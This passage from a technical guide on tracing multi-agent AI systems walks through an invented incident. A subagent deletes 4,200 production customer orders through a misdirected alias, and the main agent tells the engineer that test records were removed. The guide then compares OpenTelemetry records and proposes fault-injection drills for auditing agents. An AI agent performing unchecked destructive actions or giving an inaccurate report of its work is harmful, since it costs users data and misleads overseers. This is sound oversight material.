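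3. `cleanup-db` is an alias in a configuration file. It led to a test database until last week, when somebody changed it to point to production.
4. A standing rule allows deletions through `cleanup-db`, so the harness doesn't ask anyone. Whoever wrote the rule did so when the alias was safe.
5. The subagent deletes 4,200 customer orders. The database reports success, the subagent reports success, and the main agent tells the engineer that the test records are gone.

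The next morning customers complain that their orders have disappeared. The investigator starts with the subagent's tool span, which in a default OpenTelemetry record might look like this:

```
name                          execute_tool run_sql
start, end                    14:07:31.2, 14:07:32.0
status                        Unset
gen_ai.operation.name         execute_tool
gen_ai.tool.name              run_sql
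gen_ai.tool.call.id           call_09
```

Content capture adds the messages on the model spans and two lines here:

```
gen_ai.tool.call.arguments    {"db": "cleanup-db", "sql": "DELETE FROM
                              orders WHERE updated_at < '2026-07-01'"}
gen_ai.tool.call.result       "DELETE 4200"
```

A full record also has these fields:

```
manifest          52c8
started by        run-810, tool call call_31
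alias resolved    cleanup-db = db-prod-1, configuration revision 61
account           maintenance_rw
approved by       rule 7, version 2: "allow DELETE on cleanup-db"
transaction       8830417, committed
rows affected     4200
old values        file 1d7e
record number     57, dropped so far: 0
```

In the main agent's run, it has a compaction event too:

```
compaction        between model calls 40 and 41
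removed           m1 to m78
summary           s1
```

The table applies the ten questions from the start of the investigation to each record. "Yes" means a reader can answer the question and point to the evidence. "Partly" means the record rules out some answers but leaves others open.

| Question | Default spans | With content | Full record | Field that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What was asked? | No | Partly | Yes | `started by`, which leads to the engineer's message |
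| 2. Which model ran? | Partly | Partly | Yes | Manifest, with the responding model |
| 3. Which instructions applied? | No | Partly | Yes | Compaction event and permission rule |
| 4. What had the agent seen? | No | Yes | Yes | Input messages |
| 5. What exactly did it do? | Partly | Yes | Yes | Tool arguments |
| 6. What did it act on, and with whose credentials? | No | Partly | Yes | Resolved alias and account |
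| 7. Who approved it? | No | No | Yes | Approval rule and its version |
| 8. What changed? | No | Partly | Yes | Transaction, row count and old values |
| 9. Which agent decided? | No | Partly | Yes | `started by` |
| 10. Is anything missing or altered? | Partly | Partly | Partly | No single field; an outside record is needed |
| **Yes / partly / no** | **0 / 3 / 7** | **2 / 7 / 1** | **9 / 1 / 0** | |

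The default record shows that the subagent used `run_sql`, but not whether the query was harmful. It includes the model's name, but not the harness version or the safety filters. For question 10, a reader can at least check that a tool span follows each model call that stopped to request a tool.

Content capture shows the deletion and everything in the subagent's input. But three main agents queued the same sentence, and only one had an engineer who protected production, so the reader can't tell which request caused the deletion. They also can't tell where `cleanup-db` led, and could reasonably conclude that the subagent deleted 4,200 test records and something else removed the customers' orders.

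With the full record, the investigator can follow `started by` to the right run and compare the engineer's message with the summary. Question 10 still gets only "partly", because revealing a missing call requires an outside record, such as the database's audit log.

This example favors the full record because it includes a queue, an alias and a standing rule, which ordinary traces handle poorly. If the subagent had run in the same process and used the server's real name, content capture would have answered questions 1 and 9 and most of question 6. Spans from the database library might also have included the server's address. The counts therefore don't predict how the three records would compare in other incidents.

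After filling in the table, the investigator still has to decide which cause mattered most. Restoring the lost instruction, the most obvious candidate, might not have saved the orders, because nothing in the subagent's input connected `cleanup-db` with production. Reruns with the instruction restored could test this. If the subagent nearly always requests the deletion anyway, the team should fix the alias and the rule first. A test limited to finding the decisive step in the run could never identify the alias change, because someone made that change before the run began.

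### A drill for a team

A team can use the same method on its own agent before anything goes wrong:

1. **Plant a fault.** Use a copy of the system with a fake production database, and write down the answers to the ten questions. One person might remove a sentence from the compaction summary or change where an alias leads.
2. **Run the agent with and without the fault.** The normal run shows whether the fault had any effect.
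3. **Remove the clues.** The llmmas-otel tool, for example, marks each affected span with `llmmas.fault.injected=true`, which would give the answer away.
4. **Give the record to someone who knows the system but didn't see the run.** They have a fixed time, perhaps two hours, and must cite a field for each answer. "Can't tell" is an acceptable answer.
5. **Score the answers.** A wrong answer should count for less than "can't tell", because it can send a team off to repair the wrong thing.
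6. **Add the missing fields and repeat** with another fault and another reader.

Planting the fault may take some programming. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that current agent frameworks rarely let developers inject faults, and that side effects such as changed database entries are difficult to check. The llmmas-otel tool can delay, drop or shorten messages between agents and make tools return errors or malformed results. For an alias or a standing rule, it's easier to edit the configuration by hand.

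Here is how part of the scoring might go if a reader received the invented incident with content capture only:

| Reader's answer | Correct answer | Score | Field to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted test records | It deleted production records | Wrong | Resolved alias |
| Can't tell who approved it | Rule 7 allowed it | Open | Approval rule and version |
| Nobody told the agent to spare production | The engineer did, and the summary dropped it | Wrong | `started by` and the compaction event |

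Before adding a field, the team should check whether the evidence was already in the record. If the reader overlooked it, a better display or search tool may help more than another field. A second reader can help the team tell whether the evidence was missing or overlooked.

Another test takes little effort and needs no reader. It borrows Zhu and Pu's method of matched pairs. The team plants the same fault in two different places, removes the times and random identifiers from both records, and compares them. If the records are identical, no reader could use them to tell the two causes apart. Because real models vary from run to run, the team replays saved model replies to keep everything else the same.

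Some drills should use a normal run without telling the reader that it is normal. Otherwise, readers learn to expect a problem in every run. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, the smallest model recognized only one of the 25 normal runs as normal.

A language model can serve as an extra reader, and it's useful to know how well it handles the team's own traces. A person should check its answers, particularly if none of them is "can't tell".

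The team should also repeat the drill after upgrading the harness or the tracing library, in case the upgrade has changed the recording defaults.
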